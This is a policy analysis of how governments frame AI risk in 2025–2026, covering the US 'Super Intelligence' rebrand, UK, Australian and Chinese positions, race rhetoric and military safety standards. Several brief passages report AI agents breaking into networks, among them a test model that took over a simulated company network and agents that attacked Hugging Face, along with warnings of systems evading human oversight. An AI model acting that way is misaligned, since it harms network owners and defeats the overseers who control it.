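On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, refers to the technology's "limitless opportunities" and mentions no dangers.

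The order keeps the legal definition of AI, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans have set. The US government's official term “Super Intelligence” therefore includes software as simple as a spam filter.

Public relations explains the name change better than any view about risk. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the image of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. It cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter safeguards and 73% opposed a new data centre in their community. According to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, Trump's reason was that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal.

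*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that Trump was borrowing a technical term that researchers had long used for a hypothetical system. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts considered the new name more aspirational than accurate. The two meanings merge easily, as in the UA.News article, which runs the words together in its headline and then explains that superintelligence does not yet exist.

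As a result, officials could easily misunderstand a warning. If a speaker tells a Pentagon audience that "superintelligence could escape human control", listeners may think the speaker means the chatbot they use at work. Some will find that absurd, while others may conclude that the government already owns the system in question. The safest course is to use the official term where the audience requires it and, as with AGI, to describe the hypothetical system by what it could do.

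The order has few legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that it changes no statute, imposes no duties on private companies and sets no penalties, although Trump wrote in October that the White House considers people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Marine Corps told its personnel to adopt the new term but keep following the same rules on security, purchasing and responsible use.

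The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition of Super Intelligence. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some systems might fall outside laws that now cover them, while a broader one could extend those laws to software that nobody currently regulates as AI.

### The accord, the task force and the renamed office

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits of their most advanced models, which people worried about loss of control had asked for. Seven months earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using one signatory's products. The accord also suited the companies, because a voluntary agreement could make binding rules seem less urgent. Nobody can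 enforce it directly, but Arnold & Porter say that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, so a judge might one day ask why a developer had skipped an audit that its competitors had promised.

In October Trump formed a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. These officials gain no new powers from the title alone, but they already had considerable ones, so the task force might matter if it gets them to act together.

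The Pentagon's main AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, followed on 13 November by becoming the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address. The department said existing programmes, tenders and partnerships would continue. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was "to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain", which repeats the race framing.

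The same office had undergone a more important change in August 2025, though it kept its name. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reported that it would now answer to the under secretary for research and engineering. A defence official presented the move as part of an "AI-first" push that would create no new layers of review. The move drew far less attention than the logo, although it determined who could set the office's priorities and overrule its head.

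| Change | Name | Authority | Money | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI office moves under the research chief, August 2025 | Same | New superior | Same | Same |
| Memorandum 11, June 2026 | Same | Less power for suppliers | No new funds | New contract terms and a rewritten weapons directive |
| Order 14434, September 2026 | New | Same | Same | Same for now, with a new definition to follow |
| White House accord, September 2026 | New | None | None | Voluntary promises |
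| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | New | Coordination | Unclear | None |
| AI office renamed, November 2026 | New | Same | Same | Same |
| Defence bills for 2027 | Department of War, in the House version | Possible command for autonomous systems | Still in dispute | Incident register and human control of lethal force, not yet law |

The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included its first separate line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion. Only $200 million of that, about 1.5%, was specifically for AI and automation. Much of the rest was for uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, so it is misleading to quote the full amount as spending on AI.

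For 2027 the administration asked for much more, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that the administration put both sums into a special budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated", and Senate appropriators moved some of the administration's other requests into the ordinary defence budget. Republicans can pass the special bill without Democratic votes only until the new Congress meets in January.

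## How other governments and international bodies present the risk

British and Chinese officials have both named loss of control as a danger in its own right, more plainly than the White House tends to. Britain has responded mostly by testing models, and China mostly by calling for international rules. In Australia, the most detailed warning came from campaigners, who ranked AI against terrorism and pandemics because the government had published no ranking of its own.

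### Britain's change of name

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it had promised to look at everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, but would gain a team on criminal misuse.

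Kyle's examples were all of misuse. In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, the government said that risks might also come "from the models themselves" (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government had therefore dropped the social harms but kept loss of control, so eWeek's headline is only half right.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. AI Now expected the government to move towards using the most advanced models in defence, where their vulnerability to hackers would itself threaten national security. The objection has some force because a body that works with a technology's buyers may come under pressure to play down the technology's faults. But AISI has kept publishing alarming results, including the 2026 test in which a model took over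 a simulated company network.

### AI in the risk register

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. According to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*, the 2023 edition classed AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a lasting problem rather than a sudden emergency such as a terrorist attack. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, separately assesses 26 such problems. It covers AI in the chapter on technology and cyber security, alongside reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

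Whether a risk is classed as acute or chronic affects what planners do. For an acute risk, they write a worst-case scenario that a department can rehearse, and they score its likelihood and impact. A chronic risk has no single scenario to rehearse. The chronic classification suits a slow transfer of decisions to machines, but not an AI agent that suddenly copies itself to outside servers.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept all risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not promise to add anything. In March another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that many experts took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously and that AISI was researching it.

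The UK government published a new edition of its National Risk Register in July 2026 with seven more risks, including interference in British democracy and several kinds of cyberattack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in which attackers disable a water company's systems and recovery takes several months. Defence Online (2026) presents AI as a threat multiplier, reporting that it is making such attacks more sophisticated and more common. The risks rated most severe were a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026).

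### The head of MI5

Sir Ken McCallum, who runs MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke about loss of control in his annual threat speech on 16 October 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he first said that terrorists were already using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks. He then said that MI5 also had to "scope out the next frontier", which he described as autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library quotes this passage in a briefing and describes the likelihood and impact of loss of control as uncertain.

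The Independent (2025) reported that McCallum said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the danger. He also said that AI might never "mean" us harm, which implies that something can be a threat without intending harm. That is an unusual view for the head of a service that spends most of its time investigating people's intentions.

McCallum put the documented harms first and the possible one second, and he said which was which. That order would suit most briefings to sceptical officials. Neither he nor Tulsi Gabbard, who testified to the Senate five months later, gave a probability. Gabbard was blunter about machines but less clear about whether she meant the present or the future.

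### Australia's borrowed ranking

*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) claims that AI endangers Australia more than terrorism does. The article appeared in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), and is based on the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* (August 2025), a study by Greg Sadler and three colleagues. The study's publisher, Good Ancestors, is a charity that campaigns for an Australian AI Act.

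Sadler and colleagues asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats. The experts came from universities, law firms and AI laboratories, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release. One contributor was Alexander Saeri, first author of the MIT survey of AI risks, so the two studies are not fully independent. The charity gave the main results in a submission to the government, Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025):

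| Threat | Likely to do at least moderate harm within five years | High impact if it happens | Government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that fail at their task | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of openly available models | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

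Each figure is the share of experts who gave that answer. "Likely" meant a chance of at least 55%, "moderate harm" meant at least nine deaths or A$20 million in damage, and "high impact" meant at least 41 deaths or A$200 million. For loss of control, 54% chose the top category, which was more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in damage.

Because the experts did not rate terrorism or pandemics, and Australia has no national risk assessment, the researchers compared the experts' answers about AI with the British government's scores for other dangers. On that basis, The Strategist rates loss of control level with pandemics in both likelihood and consequence. It rates all five AI threats above terrorist attacks on public transport.

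This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The experts estimated the likelihood of moderate harm or worse, and separately said how severe the harm might be. If loss of control had a 15% chance of causing at least moderate harm, and only one such case in ten were catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.5%. The top category is also very wide. An AI disaster that killed 1,100 people would be in the same category as the pandemic in Britain's 2023 register, which could kill up to 840,000.

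The Strategist puts the chance of harm from loss of control at 10–20% and calls this "far from a remote chance". On the official British scale of probability words, 10–20% is "highly unlikely". Both phrases are accurate, but a minister would probably react to them differently.

The 78–93% who called government measures inadequate are a small group of about 50 to 60 people, and experts who agree to help with such a study may well be more worried than their colleagues. The article's best argument is that nobody in Australia is responsible for general-purpose models, although the medicines regulator can handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator can handle AI in aircraft. An official can check this without relying on a survey or trusting anyone's forecast.

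The Australian public also seems worried, specifically about the misuse of AI. The Australian National University asked more than 12,000 people to rate 15 threats. Startup Daily (2025) reports that the top threat in July 2025 was the use of AI to attack Australian people and businesses, which 77% considered a major or moderate threat. That question didn't measure concern about loss of control.

By January 2026 the government was about to launch an Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The campaigners had also wanted an AI Act, but the government had decided in December to rely mainly on existing laws. The survey probably had little influence on the decision to create the institute, because Australia had already joined an international statement supporting such institutes in May 2024.

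### How China describes loss of control

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, lists the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The framework is guidance rather than law, and it also covers more ordinary problems such as leaked data and false content. A second version followed a year later and made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles, whereas Trump's order on Super Intelligence mentions no dangers.

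Governments differ most on military power. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations arms talks, China said that countries should keep weapons under human control and not use AI to seek absolute military advantage. The head of the Pentagon's AI office, by contrast, defines its mission as military superiority in every domain. At a defence forum in Beijing in September 2026, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, called for more dialogue as rivalry over AI and outer space grows, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

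An American official has good reason to be sceptical of Chinese calls for restraint on AI. China's armed forces are also developing AI for war, and a country that thinks it is behind has an interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. The official should be equally sceptical of an American speaker who wants China to slow down first.

The Chinese and US governments are closer than they appear in what they mean by "control". Chinese policy has long called for "secure and controllable" technology, which often means technology that a foreign supplier cannot cut off. Trump's June 2026 memorandum also calls for controllable AI and forbids suppliers from disabling it without approval. In either country, an official who promises to keep AI under control may mean control over the machine, over the company that made it, or both, so a briefer who hears the phrase in a negotiation should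 ask which the official means.

### One dialogue with two names

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi said at the meeting that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The two governments had already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports.

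Axios reported the next day that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. According to Reuters, China said only that it valued the American use of the term, and the Chinese statement of 26 September calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump made "Super Intelligence" the official American term three days later.

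The two names cover the same systems unless the United States adopts a narrower legal definition of Super Intelligence. With a narrower definition, a false report written by a chatbot, like the one about the Chinese ship, might count as an incident in Beijing but not in Washington. The definition matters much more than the name because an incident channel depends on both sides knowing what they have to report.

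In Lima in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a precedent by agreeing that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls this encouraging but notes that it is not binding. The agreement also doesn't cover AI in the systems that inform leaders about events, where AI could make them too confident in bad information. Launch authority was probably the easiest thing to agree on because neither leader wanted to give it up.

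### The Security Council briefing

The day before Trump and Xi met, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened. Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and named biological weapons and loss of control as the main dangers. He wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", but warned against "doomerism".

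In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, says that governments should not accept AI companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race", because the race is the product of choices, including the companies' own. This is a weakness in the race framing when developers use it. A company may be right that it cannot slow down alone, but it has also helped to create the race.

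Clément Delangue of Hugging Face described how his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. His story does not fit the usual framings well, because American agents attacked, a Chinese model helped to stop them, and safeguards against misuse hindered the defender. Delangue concluded that the world needs open-source AI. His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but officials who want to restrict models still have to explain how defenders would get access to them.

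Governments mostly restated their existing positions. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and international cooperation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

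The United States can veto any UN Security Council resolution, so a global regulator is not achievable while the US opposes it. Some of Amodei's proposals, such as incident reporting, would not need such a regulator.

### What was said at Shangri-La

At the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, Asia's main annual meeting of defence ministers and military chiefs, held from 29 to 31 May 2026, AI overshadowed nuclear weapons as a threat in a single panel on strategic stability. This is the account in News Times' *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026), which appears to reprint the original Bloomberg report. The headline of The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* applies the claim to the whole forum. The newsletter International Intrigue's *Eat this summit sandwich* calls the panel's best-known remark one of the few mentions of AI at the forum.

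Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, worried that AI would shorten the cycle in which officers observe, orient, decide and act until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". "People will act irrationally, and the actions will be extreme," he said. Mothership (2026) reports that Meng, who spoke before him and appears to have been a Chinese major general, had warned that AI might make armed forces more effective but could take a war in an uncontrolled direction.

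Pakistan and India both have nuclear weapons and fought each other in 2025, so Zakria was describing a problem his own officers could face. A briefer can cite him as a senior commander who thinks AI makes a crisis more dangerous, but his remarks don't show that Asia's defence ministers now fear AI more than nuclear war. Singapore's defence officials went further in July and warned that technology was becoming an "actor in its own right" (CNA, *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'*, 2026).

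### Which framings travel

Misuse by terrorists and criminals is the easiest framing to present to other governments, because no government wants them to have better weapons. Kyle, McCallum, Amodei and the Australian researchers all used it. Misuse by states is harder to present, because what one country calls misuse of AI in a cyberattack another may call intelligence work.

The danger of faster decisions also concerns people in several countries. Chinese and Pakistani officers raised it on the same panel, and American practitioners ranked it as their top concern about military AI. Countries can describe this danger without accusing each other. They can describe loss of control the same way, but they disagree about who should prevent it.

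The race framing depends much more on where the listener lives. China will not accept a description of itself as the threat, and a smaller ally may draw the opposite policy conclusion. Researchers writing in The Strategist agree that the United States and China are racing and compare this to the nuclear arms race, but they conclude that Australia should urge both to slow down. Australia cannot win the race, so it has little reason to want the race to speed up. An American briefing that calls for beating China would need a different recommendation for the Australian government.

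Institutions' names depend most on domestic politics. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the United States renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and Australia chose "Safety" for a new institute a few months later. The three bodies do similar work, so a briefer should compare what they test and whom they report to before drawing conclusions from their names.

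## Whether security framing can backfire

A government that accepts AI as a security threat may respond in ways that make the danger worse. Critics argue that describing AI development as a race speeds it up, that the language of safety has disguised lower safety standards, that secrecy shuts out scrutiny, and that exaggerated warnings make officials ignore accurate ones. Defenders reply that security agencies have money, information and legal powers that nobody else can bring to the problem, and that governments have also suffered badly from ignoring warnings.

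### How something becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described security as something people create partly by speaking. A speaker with some authority claims that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, usually the state, and asks for exceptional measures such as secrecy or emergency powers. This attempt at securitization succeeds if an audience, such as a legislature, accepts the claim and tolerates the measures. People can securitize a trivial danger while neglecting a deadly one, so success doesn't show that the danger is real.

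Lawmakers can also reject a policy that is presented as a security need. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. It distinguishes threat-based language, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, from risk-based language, which treats harm as something to manage with precautions and regulation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, 10.7% of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%. The commission and the White House had different jobs and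 would probably have written differently whatever they thought of AI, but the comparison shows that people can use "security" to request quite different things.

A speaker can also say that all of humanity, rather than one state, is in danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite research by Nathan Sears, who found that such appeals have tended to fail when great powers put their rivalry first. A defence ministry that is warned about a danger to everyone may therefore respond with a plan to beat a rival state.

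The result also depends on which institutions take up the warning. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words occur near "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest was "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. Word counts are weak evidence of what regulators do, but these fit the usual view that Europe certifies products, the United States manages technical performance and China controls content.

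### Does talk of a race speed up the race?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats talk of an AI race and an actual race as separate dangers. Either could lead developers to neglect safety or could make conflict more likely. Such talk can also start a race. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they may cut testing to keep up, and Chinese officials who see this may do the same. A *Foreign Affairs* article excerpted by CNAS (2019) argued that the real danger was a rush to deploy unsafe systems, not falling behind.

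Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, applies the argument to regulation. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it makes sense only if three things are true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers down substantially.
- The country is safer overall if it races without them.

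Abiri rejects all three. He disputes that a lead would last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On speed, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He also argues that racing without rules makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier and leaves every country with systems it may not be able to control.

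Abiri's evidence on the lead is useful but limited, because a gap between public chatbots doesn't show who is ahead in military use. Fast copying also weakens part of his case, since American rules cannot restrain a foreign model that is nearly as good, though they can still make American systems safer. If Abiri is right that good rules slow development only a little, a country should keep them whatever its rival does. "Mutually assured deregulation" would then be a mistake that either side could correct without a treaty.

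Some evidence supports the argument. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy put the risk of moving slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. Abiri also notes that in July 2023 China dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, and that scholars connect its lighter rules to the AI race. But China kept its security assessments and content controls, and in 2025 it made preventing loss of control a guiding principle of its safety framework. So the rules have not all become looser, despite talk of a race.

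The effects of rhetoric are also hard to separate from the effects of policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls provoke Chinese retaliation, and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Chinese leaders would have had reason to respond to the loss of advanced chips even if no American had mentioned a race.

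Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. China could still be competing hard to sell AI and put it in weapons, so an American official who treats all Chinese AI spending as part of a race to superintelligence could help start one.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that persuading officials to take superintelligence seriously might make war more likely. Leaders who dismiss it as science fiction may neglect the danger of losing control of it, but they also have little reason to attack a rival's laboratories. A briefing that convinces them a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough makes them take the danger more seriously, which might win money for safety research, but it also gives them a reason to attack.

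### Lower standards in the name of safety

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have weakened the standards that governments use for dangerous technology. They say these groups use fears of a race and of human extinction to justify rapid adoption of AI, and replace established safety methods with vaguer ones under the same names.

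Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, argued that experts should estimate risks but that, in a democracy, society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk people accept in everyday life, though he wanted designers to aim much lower.

Engineers turn a limit like this into a requirement for each safeguard. One common scale has four safety integrity levels:

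| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose an air-defence system would fire on a friendly aircraft twice a year without a safeguard, and the armed forces will accept one such accident in 1,000 years. The safeguard has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it can fail at most once in 2,000 uses and needs level 3. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, testers would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a failure. The developer then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets the limit in a particular use.

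The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, rates each hazard by severity and probability, and more senior officials must accept more serious risks. Its most severe category, "catastrophic", starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million. AI researchers usually mean millions of deaths by the word, so a briefer who uses it with weapons engineers should define it.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have replaced this system in several ways:

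- Developers describe safety as "alignment" or a lack of dangerous capabilities, instead of the prevention of harm in a particular use.
- Google DeepMind's safety framework derives a target from a safety case, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit somebody has already set.
- "Red-teaming" has come to mean prompting a model for harmful answers. In cybersecurity it is a staged attack on an organisation to test how well it detects and responds.
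- General benchmarks take the place of tests for a specific job. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design and not vehicles in general.

A procurement officer who sees the words "safety case" may think a product has met a standard that nobody applied. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this problem has reached the armed forces, citing Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. The task force tested general capabilities, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

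Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strong on procurement, because a model that answers exam questions well may still be a poor targeting aid. It is weaker as a case against all the newer tests, because a safety case for repair-scheduling software would not reveal that the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. Governments therefore need tests of dangerous capabilities as well, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that traditional methods can improve them. They also dismiss the prospect of AI systems acting on their own as speculative, which is harder to justify since the break-ins of July 2026.

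They also group together people who want different things. Many who warn of extinction want stricter testing and slower deployment, while the race argument is the main one that leads to waivers. But the same speaker can make both arguments. According to Abiri, Anthropic warned Congress of grave threats from AI in 2023, and in 2025 urged the government to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

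The charge that standards have fallen could in principle be tested by checking whether the Pentagon accepts a higher failure rate from an AI system than it accepted from older equipment doing the same job. An auditor with access to the contracts could do this, but most outsiders lack that access.

### Secrecy and executive power

Khlaaf and Myers West note that a military AI system has two layers of secrecy, because the developer protects its trade secrets and the armed forces classify how they use the product. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that security agencies can restrict who takes part in a programme and control the public account of it. As a result, critics cannot show that a threat is exaggerated or a system is failing, and the officials who could may have reasons not to.

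An American legal case shows how this can happen. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued for the accident report. The government said releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment.

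The false intelligence report about the Chinese ship in 2026 is a more recent warning. The public knows about it only because people spoke anonymously to CNN. A president can also replace a security memorandum on AI without a vote in Congress, which adds to the problem.

Some secrecy is still necessary, for example about the steps by which a model helped a tester design a weapon. Legislators, auditors and inspectors with security clearance can examine such work in private, and a security body can still publish a good deal, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. In practice, oversight depends on whether anyone outside the chain of command can see the test results and report a problem.

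Many AI rules also don't need exceptional powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, much as drug and aviation companies report to their regulators. But they think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. A briefer who wants only incident reports can ask for them as ordinary regulation.

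### The cost of false alarms

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap". Some officials forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was probably four. The United States was far ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

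In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, and inspectors found no stockpiles. When the British government asked Parliament in August 2013 to support military action over a chemical attack in Syria, the prime minister, David Cameron, admitted that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. Parliament refused, and United Nations inspectors soon confirmed that sarin had been used on a large scale.

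So exaggeration did Kennedy little harm, and its main harm was a larger arms race. The Iraq error did damage credibility, and other people bore the consequences. A simple calculation shows how false alarms make later warnings less credible. Suppose an official thinks a briefer is equally likely to be careful, with warnings that come true 60% of the time, or alarmist, with warnings that come true 10% of the time. The official gives the first warning a 35% chance of being right. After three false alarms, the official gives the fourth warning only about a 14% chance, even if the evidence for it is just as good.

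AI differs from both cases in ways that help and hurt the briefer. Photographs and inspectors could settle whether the missiles and stockpiles existed. Independent testers can also check some claims about AI, such as whether a model can break into a network, but nobody can observe a future loss of control. AI also changes so quickly that a claim can be false when made and true a year later. In the earlier cases, governments warned about an enemy's weapons, whereas AI companies often warn about their own products. Klippenstein thinks they gain from doing so, but the warnings also invite regulation.

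Vague deadlines make it hard to judge whether past warnings were right. The period that Dario Amodei gave in his 2023 warning about biological attacks is nearly over, and there has been no known large-scale attack using AI. But he was warning about what AI could make possible, so his defenders and critics can still disagree about whether he was right.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a related complaint, that talk of existential risk draws attention and regulation away from people AI already harms. This is plausible where the same few officials handle both issues. But Biden's order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, so one policy can address both. Supporting the complaint would require evidence that work on one had displaced work on the other.

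### Why use security framing at all?

Some work on AI risk needs a security agency. Testers have to know nuclear weapons secrets to find out whether a model gives them away. Anthropic has worked on such tests with the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and no university could run them alone. Work on AI risk is also easier to fund when the case for it rests on security. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. And only a government can block exports, expel spies or order a company to disconnect a system.

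National measures can protect other countries too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that requires AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies, which also keeps the models from terrorists. They argue that states can often act alone before they are ready for a treaty, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. The precedent is less encouraging than they suggest because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme.

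Rivals may also race however the risk is framed. Xi Jinping told senior officials in 2018, years before ChatGPT, to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies. Companies also compete for customers without encouragement from defence ministries. If a rival is already moving as fast as it can, an American briefer who avoids the word "race" won't slow it down, and may leave officials unprepared.

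Governments have also suffered from taking warnings too lightly. On 6 August 2001, five weeks before the 11 September attacks, the CIA gave President Bush a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, months after Covid-19 arrived.

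Like the false alarms, these cases can't show how often a warning deserves action, because people remember the ignored warnings that came true and forget the many that didn't. Cygnus also shows the limits of security framing. Pandemic influenza was already among the most serious dangers on Britain's risk register, but calling it a security risk had produced an exercise but not adequate preparation. Keeping the report on the exercise private made it easier to ignore.

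The case for security framing is strongest for work a state can do itself, such as testing models and protecting them from theft. It is weaker for dangers that a rival must also help prevent, because the language that wins a defence ministry's support may make that rival less willing to cooperate.

### Cause or excuse

Every one of these criticisms assumes that framing changes what governments do. A framing causes a policy if officials would have chosen differently without it, and merely justifies the policy if they had already decided. Four kinds of evidence help to tell them apart:

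| Evidence | If the framing caused the policy | If it only justified the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials changed their plans after hearing it | Drafts of the policy are older than the argument |
| Cost | Officials follow it even when it hurts their allies or supporters | They drop it when it becomes expensive |
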